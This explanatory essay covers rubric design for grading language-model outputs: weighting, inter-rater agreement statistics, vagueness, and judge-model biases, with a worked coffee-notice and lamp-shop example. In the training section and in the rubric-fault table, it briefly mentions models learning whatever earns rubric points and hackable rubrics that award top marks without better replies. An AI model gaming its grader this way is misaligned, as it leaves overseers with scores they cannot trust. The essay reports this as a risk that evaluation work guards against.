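# Writing Rubrics for Subjective Qualities: Humour, Concision, Non-Hallucination and the Instability of Vague Criteria

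## What a rubric is and how it produces a score

A rubric is a written set of criteria for grading a piece of work, with rules for scoring each criterion and combining the scores. Teachers have long marked essays this way. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use rubrics to grade what those models write, especially where no program can check the answer. A program can test whether code works, but none can reliably tell whether a joke is funny or a reply is concise, and only sometimes can one check a reply for hallucination, which is content the model made up. In the remaining cases a grader has to judge, and a rubric is meant to make different graders, or the same grader on different days, apply the same standard.

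### From a reply to a number

Suppose an office manager gives a model a short note: the coffee machine is broken, and a technician is coming on Thursday. The manager wants a funny notice of at most 35 words. The model replies:

> The coffee machine has resigned, effective immediately, citing burnout. A technician will try to talk it round on Thursday at 9 a.m. Until then, please be kind to one another.

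A small rubric for this task might have three criteria, each a single requirement or quality that receives its own verdict.

| Criterion | Scale and anchors | Weight | Verdict | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0: no joke. 1: a joke that would fit any notice. 2: a joke that depends on the details of this one. 3: as for 2, and a colleague would repeat it. | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Concision | Yes or no: the notice has at most 35 words. | 1 | Yes (30 words) | 1 |
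| Faithfulness | Yes or no: apart from the joke, every detail in the notice is also in the manager's note. | 2 | No ("9 a.m.") | 0 |

The scale is the set of scores that a grader may give. The descriptions beside the humour scores are anchors, which define what each score means so that one grader's 2 is not another's 3. The other two criteria are checks, or yes/no questions, and need no anchors beyond their own wording. That wording still needs care, because without "apart from the joke", a literal-minded grader would fail the notice for saying that a coffee machine had resigned. The grader can be a person, called a rater in this literature, or a language model, called a judge.

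What remains is the aggregation rule, which turns the separate verdicts into one result. A common rule multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products and divides by the total weight:

(3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / (3 + 1 + 2) = 3/6 = 0.5

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with yes/no criteria only. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, extends the formula to scales with several levels. It gives each level a value between 0 and 1, as the table does for humour.

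The 0.5 depends as much on the aggregation rule as on the rater's judgment. A rater who would repeat the burnout line to a colleague gives humour a 3, which raises the total to 0.67. Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights, which subtract points when a fault is present but don't change the maximum. If the invented detail has a weight of −2, the same three verdicts produce (2 + 1 − 2) / 4 = 0.25. If the output must pass every check, the notice fails because of that detail, since someone may turn up at nine to meet a technician who is not there. The judge can also see the whole rubric and return one overall rating, with no formula. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results that way, though they concede that the explicit formula is easier to interpret.

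### From student essays to language models

The word "rubric" comes from *ruber*, Latin for red. Monks who copied sacred books opened each section with a large red letter, and by the fifteenth century a rubric was a section heading. In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997), the education researcher James Popham traces the modern sense to a couple of decades earlier, when specialists who scored students' compositions borrowed the word for their scoring rules. He notes that "scoring guide" would have been clearer. His list of a rubric's essential parts is close to the one above: criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a strategy for scoring, which may be holistic (one overall judgment with all the criteria in mind) or analytic (one score per criterion).

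Without a rubric, graders can disagree widely about the same piece of writing. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers, who included English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, used their own standards. About 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between readers was 0.31, where 1 would mean that two readers' grades rose and fell exactly together.

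The three researchers analysed which grades moved together and found five "schools of thought" among the readers. *To Tell the Truth*, the opening chapter of Bob Broad's book *What We Really Value*, traces the standard five-part writing rubric to the factors behind those schools: ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. Broad credits rubrics with making the grading of real writing respectable, affordable and open to challenge. But he thinks they Achieve agreement too easily, by leaving out dozens of things readers respond to, such as tone, and by treating honest differences of taste as error. That objection applies at least as strongly to jokes as to freshman essays.

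Language models came into serious use as graders in 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. It agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. GPT-4 gave an overall verdict, but later evaluations divided the verdict into parts. For example, physicians wrote detailed rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations.

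Rubric scores were next used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a prompt, each reply earns a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded replies more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check the answer. Gunjal and colleagues extended it to medicine and science. A stronger model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and a judge graded 16 replies per prompt against them. On HealthBench, the resulting model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating. Its advantage over a model trained with a judge that could see the reference answer was small, so part of the gain probably comes from the reference and not from the rubric format. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.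 *Open Rubric System* (2026) lists about ten other projects from 2025 and 2026 that train on rubrics. A badly written criterion does more harm in training than in evaluation, because the model gets thousands of chances to learn whatever earns the points.

With so many uses in circulation, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, define a rubric for language models by four properties:

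- explicit: the criteria are there in words;
- structured: the criteria stand in stated relations to one another;
- decomposable: the criteria divide into mutually independent units;
- verifiable: a grader can assess each criterion separately, and another grader could reproduce the verdict.

The coffee rubric clearly has the first property, and its weights give it the second. Its criteria are only roughly independent, since cutting the last sentence would shorten the notice and might also make it less funny. It only partly has the fourth property, because anyone can count to 35 but must guess whether "a colleague would repeat it". The definition is best read as an ideal that subjective criteria approach to different degrees. All four properties concern the form of the criteria and how easy they are to apply, so a rubric could have all four and still measure the wrong thing.

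### Reliability and validity

A rubric can fail in reliability or in validity, two terms from measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with turning concepts into numbers. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent gradings of the same output agree. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality that its users take it to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to model judges, treating random error, which scatters scores, as a problem of reliability and systematic error, which biases them, as a problem of validity. Averaging over many gradings reduces random error but not systematic error.

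A rubric could score humour by counting exclamation marks, with one point for each, up to five. Raters who count correctly will always agree, so the rubric is perfectly reliable. But it gives the coffee notice 0 and gives "Meeting moved to room 4!!!!!" 5, even though the meeting notice contains no joke.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this into a two-part test. A valid judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the quality in question alone, and change when an edit changes that quality. The exclamation-mark rubric fails both parts. Adding a mark to the coffee notice raises its score, though the joke is the same, and deleting "citing burnout" removes the best of the joke but leaves the score unchanged. They argue that earlier checks of model judges covered only the first part, which a judge that always gave the same score would pass.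 Across seven judges, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that left the quality alone, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that altered it. The judges were assessing whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, so the gap may be a different size for humour or concision. But the result does show that a judge's consistency is not evidence of its validity.

It is harder to say whether a grading can be valid without being reliable. Even the 1961 study, in a passage Broad quotes, accepted that competent readers "will genuinely differ in tastes and standards". Two raters who disagree about a joke may both be accurately reporting what amuses them.

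### Kappa and alpha

The obvious measure of reliability, the share of items on which two raters agree, is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters read the same 100 jokes, each call 90 of them funny, and agree on 84. Their 84% agreement is only slightly better than chance, because two raters who never read the jokes and said "funny" at random 90% of the time would agree about 82% of the time.

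Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the chance agreement, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, one multiplies the two raters' shares for each category and adds the products. Both raters say "funny" 90% of the time and "not funny" 10% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Then:

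kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18 ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. They both rated 82 jokes funny and split on 16. Each rater rejected 10 jokes, but only 2 of those were the same.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of items. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a medical paper that uses kappa to compare raters, also notes this. If each rater had called half the jokes funny, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68, above the 0.6 that researchers generally regard as substantial. So a low kappa on a set of mostly good jokes may reflect the set as much as the raters, and adding more bad jokes would test the raters better.

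Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. Rao and Callison-Burch had two model judges apply 931 weighted yes/no criteria to the answers of three AI research assistants. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, less often than the joke raters, but their kappa was higher, at 0.53. These figures imply that the judges would have agreed on only about 54% of the verdicts by chance, which left them far more room than the joke raters to agree beyond chance.

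Cohen's kappa compares exactly two raters on items that both have rated. Few grading projects are that simple. Five people may share the work, some may skip items, and the scale may run from 0 to 3. Krippendorff's alpha handles such cases. It compares the disagreement among any number of raters with the disagreement expected by chance, even when some ratings are missing, and it can treat 2 versus 3 as a smaller disagreement than 0 versus 3. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* prefers alpha to Fleiss' kappa, another measure for several raters, when ratings are missing or the scale has an order. Neither kappa nor alpha measures validity, since two raters who did nothing but count exclamation marks carefully would score 1 on both.

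### Absolute scoring and pairwise comparison

The grader gave the coffee notice its 0.5 without seeing any other notice, which is called absolute scoring. In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie.

Zheng and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each method. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so ten notices make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Absolute scores may miss small differences and are likely to shift when the judge model changes. A pairwise verdict doesn't show how good either notice is, so one still wins even if both invent a time for the technician's visit.

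A judge model can reach a different verdict when it compares two replies than when it scores each one alone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot replies and rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The four judges, all open Llama and Qwen models, changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the replies side by side, and in about 9% when they scored each reply alone. On a separate set of replies built to be equal in quality, absolute scoring produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases, compared with 2% to 7% for pairwise comparison. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in two small OpenAI models. Their average scores for the two replies differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, with no significant difference overall, but in pairwise mode they still picked winners,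 and often picked a different one when asked again.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, reached a more favourable conclusion about pairwise comparison. The judge was GPT-5, a stronger model. When scoring replies from 0 to 100, it used only about twenty distinct scores, so 59.8% of 7,000 pairs tied. When it compared the same replies directly, 3.9% tied. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one reply, GPT-5 picked that reply in direct comparison 78.5% of the time.

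The judges may account for part of the contrast, but the findings are compatible, because seeing two replies together magnifies small differences of every kind. This helps when one reply is slightly better, but when the replies differ only in tone, or hardly at all, it can lead judges to prefer one without good reason. A manager with four accurate drafts of the coffee notice would benefit from having them compared in pairs. To find out whether a draft is fit to post, the manager needs an absolute verdict, and in this case a check that catches "9 a.m."

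## What makes a criterion vague

A check that catches "9 a.m." is easy to write because the grader only has to compare the notice with the manager's note. Suppose the manager adds the criterion "The reply is appropriate." One rater passes the coffee notice, another fails it over the words "citing burnout", and both complain that the criterion is vague. They could be describing any of four problems, each of which needs its own test and repair: the manager left out a fact they need, "appropriate" has several meanings, the notice is a borderline case, or the two raters hold different standards.

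### Underspecification

The philosopher Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, recalls a benefits officer who asked whether his children were young enough for his insurance policy. When he answered that both were over 21, she told him this was too vague, since some children stay eligible until they turn 26. His answer was clear but lacked the detail she needed, though it would have been enough for someone who only wanted to know whether the children could vote. Soames separates this everyday sense of "vague" from the technical one, which concerns borderline cases.

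A criterion can be vague because its author left out the audience, the purpose or the source for checking the reply. The coffee notice may be fine on a kitchen door but wrong at a reception desk where clients sign in. Raters can test for this fault by grading again with the missing fact supplied. If they disagreed because one pictured the kitchen and the other the reception desk, the disagreement ends once the manager tells them the notice is for the kitchen. Adding that fact to the criterion fixes the fault and takes only a few words.

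A criterion can be vague even when each of its words has only one meaning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), a customer orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked. The customer would be annoyed to get it raw in a restaurant, but not at a butcher's. People fill such gaps from their surroundings. A judge model often has only the prompt, the reply and the rubric, so the rubric's writer has to spell out what anyone in the office would already know.

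### Ambiguity

A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. If one rater takes "appropriate" to mean "free of anything offensive" and another takes it to mean "in the right tone for an official notice", they are answering different questions and may not notice.

Linguists test whether a word is ambiguous by both asserting and denying it of the same thing. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true of a riverbank, so "bank" is ambiguous. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot be true, so "aunt" is general rather than ambiguous, even though it covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. The same test works on a criterion. A grader could say "The notice is appropriate, since nobody could take offence, but it isn't appropriate, since building management wants plain language" without contradicting themselves, so the criterion contains two requirements. The rubric's author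 should choose one or write a check for each.

The test is not foolproof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even "that man is tall but he's not tall" can make some sense if the speakers have different comparison groups in mind, and "tall" isn't usually considered ambiguous. A linguist might likewise argue that "appropriate" has one broad meaning, "suitable", and that the manager hasn't said in what respect. Either way, the rubric's author has to name the respect that matters.

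### Borderline cases

In the strict sense, a term is vague if it can be unclear whether it applies even when everyone knows the facts and agrees on its meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, most philosophers accept that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him more precisely wouldn't settle the question. An absolute borderline case is one that no inquiry could settle. Other cases are borderline only relative to a method. For example, a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index.

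Suppose the manager specifies that the notice is for the kitchen and that "appropriate" means "no colleague could reasonably feel mocked". A notice saying the machine has "resigned" passes, while one saying it resigned "citing burnout, like Dave in Accounts" fails. "Citing burnout" and "citing burnout, like half of Accounts" fall between them. The test for vagueness is to put cases like these in order and ask raters which is the first to fail. If raters choose different cases, or one rater chooses a different case on another day, and nobody can name a fact that would settle where the line falls, the criterion is vague in the strict sense.

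*Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, models "tall" with a threshold that varies around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so the probability that someone counts as tall rises gradually with height. Similarly, if a check is vague, the share of raters who pass each notice should fall gradually as the jokes get closer to Dave.

An author can resolve an ambiguity by stating which meaning applies, but can't settle borderline cases that way. Nobody can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. A sharp cut-off replaces the old concept with a new one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging by its simplicity, its usefulness and how much ordinary usage it preserves. A cut-off preserves more ordinary usage if it falls among the doubtful cases rather than the clear ones. "No jokes about health" would therefore be a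 reasonable cut-off for the kitchen notice, whereas "no jokes" would fail notices that nobody minds. A third verdict, "borderline", lets raters record their doubt, though they will then differ over where "borderline" begins.

### Contested standards

The two raters may disagree even if they know where the notice will be posted, agree on what the word means and understand each other. One thinks a workplace notice should cheer people up, while the other thinks burnout is an illness and shouldn't be joked about.

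Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, asked why people keep arguing over words such as "art" and "democracy" after discovering that they use them differently. That discovery should end a purely verbal dispute, but in these disputes each side maintains that its own use is the proper one and supports this with respectable arguments and evidence. This suggests a test for a criterion such as "appropriate". Two raters who disagree about it each describe the other's standard and predict the other's verdicts, and are then offered a separate label for each standard, say "cheering" and "tactful". If they accept the labels and stop arguing, the word was ambiguous. If they still argue over which standard "appropriate" ought to mean, the criterion is contested.

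Gallie's model case is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for swerve or spin. There are no points or official judges, and the title goes to whoever plays the game best, so each team's supporters sincerely call their own side the champions. Gallie draws five conditions from this case: (1) the concept must credit an achievement, (2) the achievement must be complex, (3) people can therefore rank its parts in different orders of importance, (4) it may change in ways nobody can predict, and (5) those who use the concept must know that others contest their use.

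The first five conditions don't rule out simple confusion, since the teams may be playing different games without realising it. Gallie therefore adds two more. All sides must trace the concept to an exemplar whose authority they accept (6), and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved (7). He admits that none of his real examples fits all seven perfectly.

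"Appropriate" easily meets the first four conditions but fits the sixth less well, since offices have no founding notice that everyone defers to. Rubric authors can still use the sixth condition by asking the raters for a few replies that all of them accept as appropriate. If such replies exist, the raters are probably disputing one standard, and the author can use the replies as anchors. If the raters can't find even one, they may be grading two qualities that should be scored separately.

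In a footnote, Gallie adds that contested concepts are also liable to be ambiguous at first and persistently vague. One criterion can therefore have every fault at once, so it makes sense to supply the facts first, then fix the meaning, then study the disagreement that remains. More careful wording won't end a dispute over standards, because any wording will favour one side. Agreement between raters is also harder to interpret as a measure of quality when several ratings are reasonable.

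### How common the faults are

Qi, Dickens and colleagues at Snorkel AI, a data company, looked for such faults in rubrics already in use (*RIFT*, 2026). Three experts each annotated 85 rubrics. The rubrics came from five collections, two written by human experts and three generated automatically, and covered general instructions, code, creative writing and research reports.

The experts first wrote free-form criticisms, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted categories of fault from them. The experts then applied and revised the categories over four rounds, until they found nothing new to add. The final list has eight faults in three groups: those that make graders inconsistent, those that make a rubric grade the wrong things, and those that make its scores less useful. There are eight partly because the instructions for revising the list specified seven to ten categories and favoured merging.

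| Group | Fault | What is wrong | Human-made rubrics | Synthetic rubrics | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | Evaluative terms without an anchor | 52.6% | 86.7% | 0.59 |
| Reliability | Non-atomic | Several requirements share one score | 26.3% | 60.0% | 0.54 |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | A checkable requirement lacks an answer key or limits on what to check | 42.1% | 46.7% | 0.73 |
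| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid | Wrong objective, or needless strictness | 63.2% | 20.0% | 0.57 |
| Content validity | Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the prompt requires | 47.4% | 36.7% | 0.69 |
| Consequential validity | Hackable | A reply can earn top marks without being better | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.74 |
| Consequential validity | Low signal | Good and bad replies get nearly the same score | 21.1% | 40.0% | 0.86 |
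| Consequential validity | Redundant criteria | Two criteria score the same thing | 26.3% | 23.3% | 0.70 |

Subjective terms without an anchor were the most common fault in synthetic rubrics and the second most common in human-made ones. The annotation rules give "appropriate", "clear", "engaging" and "professional" as examples. A rubric avoids the fault if it explains the term through examples, a threshold, a checklist or a decision rule, even if the term stays somewhat subjective. So a criterion that awards ten points because "the summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" has the fault. The label covers ambiguous terms, borderline cases and contested standards alike, though each needs a different kind of anchor. Missing sources mostly come under a separate label, "ungrounded", for example when a rubric gives ten points for correct totals on thirty invoices but doesn't supply the totals.

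The percentages deserve some caution. They fit samples of 19 human-made and 30 synthetic rubrics, so the comparison seems to rest on about fifty rubrics. The two kinds also came from collections with different tasks, which could explain part of the difference.

Even so, the contrast in the fourth row is large. Human authors left fewer terms without an anchor than models did, but they graded the wrong objective or demanded something needlessly specific more than three times as often. The annotation guide illustrates this fault with a precise rubric that awards a haiku about winter five points for academic citations and another five for formatting them in APA style. Qi and colleagues recommend having models draft rubrics for broad coverage and experts refine them.

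The experts agreed on 87% of paired judgments, with an average kappa of 0.64, though the eight values in the table average about 0.68. Raw agreement was lowest, at 80%, on whether a rubric was misaligned or rigid, although kappa was slightly lower for "non-atomic". Qi and colleagues attribute the 80% figure to different thresholds for misalignment and strictness. "Needlessly strict" is itself a criterion with borderline cases, and the three experts couldn't apply it uniformly even with written decision rules.

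The harm these faults do is less clear. On two of the synthetic collections, rubrics averaged 3.66 faults where the judge disagreed with human preferences and 3.15 where it agreed. The correlation was 0.16, so the number of faults accounts for under 3% of the variation in agreement.

Automatic detection is also weaker than it appears. GPT-5.2 identified subjective rubrics with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1, a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. But roughly 73% of the rubrics in the comparison were subjective, and if the 50 test rubrics had a similar share, flagging every one would have scored about 0.85. The model correctly identified none of the hackable rubrics.

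### The case for removing all vagueness

Many people who write rubrics would say that a vague criterion is just an unfinished one. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A criterion should lead different graders to the same verdict on the same output.
2. A vague criterion leaves a gap, which different graders fill differently.
3. The resulting differences are errors and reveal nothing about the quality of the output.
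4. An author can always close the gap without losing what the criterion was for.

It follows that authors should keep rewriting until the graders agree.

A British law of 1933 makes it an offence to neglect a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering or injury to health. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott points out, in a passage that Soames quotes, that a parent who wants to hire a thirteen-year-old babysitter can't tell from this wording whether that would be legal. A law that banned leaving a child under ten with anyone under fourteen would settle the question for both parents and prosecutors.

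The first premise is sound but limited, since a rubric that counts exclamation marks also satisfies it. The second overstates the problem, because a vague criterion can work well for most outputs and cause trouble only in borderline cases. For example, people can tell without an age table that leaving a newborn alone all day is neglect and leaving a fifteen-year-old alone for a few hours is not.

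Soames gives the best reason to reject the fourth premise. Whether a child is neglected depends on food, safety, medical care, education, emotional health and much else, and strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. Even if we consider only the cases on which more than 90% of people agree, he suspects that a list of specific behaviours identifying them would be stupefying to write at best and practically impossible at worst. A parent guided by such a list would miss much of what the law is for. "Appropriate" also depends on factors that can offset one another, since a warm tone can excuse some informality. A rubric that replaced it with ten checks could still fail a notice that every rater likes.

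Soames also describes how vagueness can make people try harder. A college administrator who needs every department to cut at least 10% could ask for exactly that. But if departments are told to cut as much as possible, with a severe penalty for doing too little, they may cut more to be safe. This only works when people fear a penalty they can't predict, so a lenient judge with a loose criterion would not have this effect on a model in training.

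None of this justifies leaving the audience unspecified or a double meaning unexplained, and authors can usually fix both easily. The two sides do differ on the remaining premise, the third, which holds that disagreement is error.

### Ambiguity collapse

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) reject that premise. They use "ambiguity" broadly, for vague terms as well as ambiguous ones. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a term has several legitimate readings and a language model settles on one, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally work out or contest its meaning. They accept that a model often has to pick a reading to be useful, but they worry about what people lose when the choice is hidden. They group these losses into nine risks, from less practice in weighing interpretations to a society in which every system reads a contested word the same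 way.

In an experiment by He and colleagues, a panel of judge models applied rules from Anthropic's constitution, a set of principles for its models' behaviour, to a range of scenarios. The judges disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of the scenarios. The team treated this as inconsistency and proposed refining the rules until it disappeared, or restricting how models may interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead see a question on which reasonable people differ. They argue that unanimous judges might have been worse, because unanimity would have made one moral view look like the only correct reading.

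People also settle ambiguous terms all the time, but the three researchers think models differ in the scale at which they do it, in how readily users accept a polished answer as final, and in leaving users no one to appeal to. As an example of a lost borderline case, they cite an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts". The Bible contains passages that come close, and a yes or no answer hides the reasons for doubt about how to classify it.

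Graders face the same problem. A definition in the rubric can settle which of several meanings is intended, but a judge that must return pass or fail still has to decide the borderline cases, and its verdict will look as though it followed from the rubric. One remedy the paper describes is to grade each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and send it to a person when the verdicts differ. This is practical, though some of the differences will be noise, since rewording can shift scores even on clear cases.

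The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't measure how often collapse does harm. It also leaves more room for precision than its title suggests. A manager who writes that "appropriate" means "no colleague could reasonably feel mocked" also rules out other readings, but does so in writing, where the second rater can object. If hidden choices are the problem, an ambiguous criterion needs a more explicit rubric. For borderline cases and contested standards, it is better to refer the doubt to a person.

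### OpenAI's political-bias rubric

The paper's main example of a rubric full of such terms is one OpenAI uses to grade ChatGPT for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five questions per topic that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, expressing political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without good reason.

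Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that terms such as "objectivity", "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification" mean different things in different political traditions, so the judge has to choose a meaning. OpenAI's published definition supports their objection to "legitimate viewpoints", because it counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and doesn't explain which viewpoints qualify. The contradiction test shows that "legitimate" has more than one sense, since a view can be legitimate because a third of voters hold it and not legitimate because the evidence is against it. Even people who agreed to judge by the evidence would meet borderline cases, and some would still dispute whether evidence is the right standard for a question about values.

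The objection is weaker for "valid justification", because the full phrase is "a valid justification under the Model Spec", OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Naming a source is the right way to fix an underspecified term, even if the source itself needs interpreting. OpenAI also refined its definitions over several rounds and checked the judge's scores against reference responses written to illustrate the objectivity it wants. But it published only a simplified version of the judge's instructions, so outsiders can't see how the full version handles the disputed terms.

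The reference responses don't score zero for bias, which OpenAI presents as a sign of a strict rubric. The judge also rates OpenAI's own examples of objectivity as somewhat biased, and a reader can't tell whether the responses or the criteria are at fault.

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. GPT-5 thinking was both the judge and one of the models tested. If it leaves a viewpoint out of an answer and doesn't count that viewpoint as legitimate when grading, the omission won't affect its bias score.

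A judge from another company can expose some of these hidden choices. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both graded pairs of replies to 250 prompts for even-handedness. Their results differed most for Meta's Llama 4, so Anthropic's staff read through those cases. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these, one reply acknowledged that the issue was complex but never dealt with the request. In others, both replies were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. The judges' scores were produced by different methods, so their thresholds didn't match exactly, but Anthropic concluded that the judges may also weight parts of the same grading prompt differently. Once somebody notices the disagreement, the rubric's author can settle in one sentence whether a polite non-answer counts as even-handed.

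## Turning a quality into a gradable criterion

One sentence can settle a known disagreement about what a quality means, but an author who starts from an undefined quality has to find the disagreements first. "The reply sounds professional" is a good example to practise on because nearly everyone thinks they know what it means.

### Six steps from a label to a criterion

A small shop sells lamps by post and has a language model draft its replies to customers. A customer called Priya reports that her lamp arrived with a cracked shade, and the model drafts this:

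> Hi Priya, oh no, that's rubbish! I'm so sorry about the shade. A new one goes out today and should reach you by Friday. Just bin the old one. Sam

The shop also has a template for complaints:

> Dear Customer, We acknowledge receipt of your correspondence and will respond in accordance with our returns policy. Kind regards, Customer Care

With only the bare label to go on, a rater who has bank letters in mind fails Sam's reply and passes the template.

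The author begins by stating the purpose and the audience:

> The reply goes to a customer of a small shop who has reported a problem. Its tone should make the customer confident that a competent person is dealing with it.

"Hi" now looks harmless and "rubbish" only doubtful. In their paper on the Autorubric toolkit, Rao and Callison-Burch borrow the principle of construct alignment from educational measurement. Under this principle, a criterion should measure the quality itself, not a stand-in such as length or formality that may not go with it. When grading professionalism, it is easy to measure formality instead.

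The second step is to collect examples. The author asks two colleagues to sort a dozen past replies into clear passes, clear failures and doubtful cases, and to give their reasons. "I'm sorry the shade arrived cracked, and a new one is on its way" is a clear pass, and "You should have opened the box more carefully" is a clear failure. The colleagues find both replies to Priya doubtful, and their reasons are more useful than their verdicts. One dislikes "rubbish" until the other points out that Sam is talking about the damage, not Priya. Both dislike the template because nobody seems to have read her message.

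Those reasons become a list of what counts and what doesn't:

> Courtesy to the customer and when mentioning anyone else counts, as do signs that the writer has read this complaint and is taking charge of it. The greeting, contractions, exclamation marks, slang about the damage, length, and whether the remedy is right do not count.

Length and the remedy matter to the shop, but they need separate criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that a score for "accurate and well-written" is hard to interpret, because a low score could mean the text is inaccurate or badly written. On a yes/no verdict, Sam's reply now passes and the template fails, the reverse of their original results.

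A yes-or-no grade is too coarse for this shop, however, because it would put the template, which is cold but harmless, in the same class as a reply that blames Priya. The shop would rewrite the template but never send the reply that blames her, so the author chooses three levels. A fourth level would be worth adding only if somebody would handle the replies in it differently.

Each level then needs an anchor:

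> 2: The reply is courteous throughout and treats the customer's particular problem as the shop's responsibility to fix.
> 1: The reply is courteous throughout but could be sent unchanged to a customer with a different problem.
> 0: The reply blames, mocks or insults the customer or anyone else.

Good anchors describe something a grader can observe. Rao and Callison-Burch contrast "cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" with "demonstrates excellent research". The second leaves the grader to decide what "excellent" means. Sam's reply gets a 2 and the template a 1. But a new reply, "What a shame about the shade!", fits none of the levels, since it is courteous and specific but leaves Priya with a broken lamp. The rubric's author therefore adds "or leaves the problem with the customer" to level 1. Finding such gaps with a few new replies takes much less work than finding them after grading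 a thousand.

The last step is the aggregation rule, which fixes how the criterion combines with the rest of the shop's rubric:

> Level 2 is worth 1 and level 1 is worth 0.5 in the weighted average. Level 0 fails the whole reply.

The shop doesn't think a correct refund makes up for an insult. If Sam adds "The warehouse lot can't pack to save their lives", a reply that would have earned top marks for tone fails outright, even though Sam is as nice to Priya as before.

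### What each choice costs

A yes/no check takes one line to write. A scale records degrees, but the author has to define every level, and graders have more ways to disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch had Google's Gemini-3-Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The model matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes/no check of factual accuracy, and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded qualities such as helpfulness. Most of its misses on those four were small, since it was within one level of the reference 85% to 93% of the time. They decline to conclude that checks are more reliable in general, because the test included only one yes/no check, and its higher score could come from the quality it measured rather than the format.

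Yes/no checks can also look steadier than they are. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that rewords the judge's instructions, notes that a judge can become less confident in a yes without changing its recorded answer, whereas the same shift on a five-point scale changes the score.

Authors who do want a scale have little reason to make it long. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found modestly better reliability with five points and no consistent further gain with seven. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that models agreed best with people on 0 to 5. Even on that scale, a panel of models grading summaries had a reliability of only 0.57 out of 1, compared with 0.93 for people, so a well-chosen scale doesn't make a subjective quality easy to grade.

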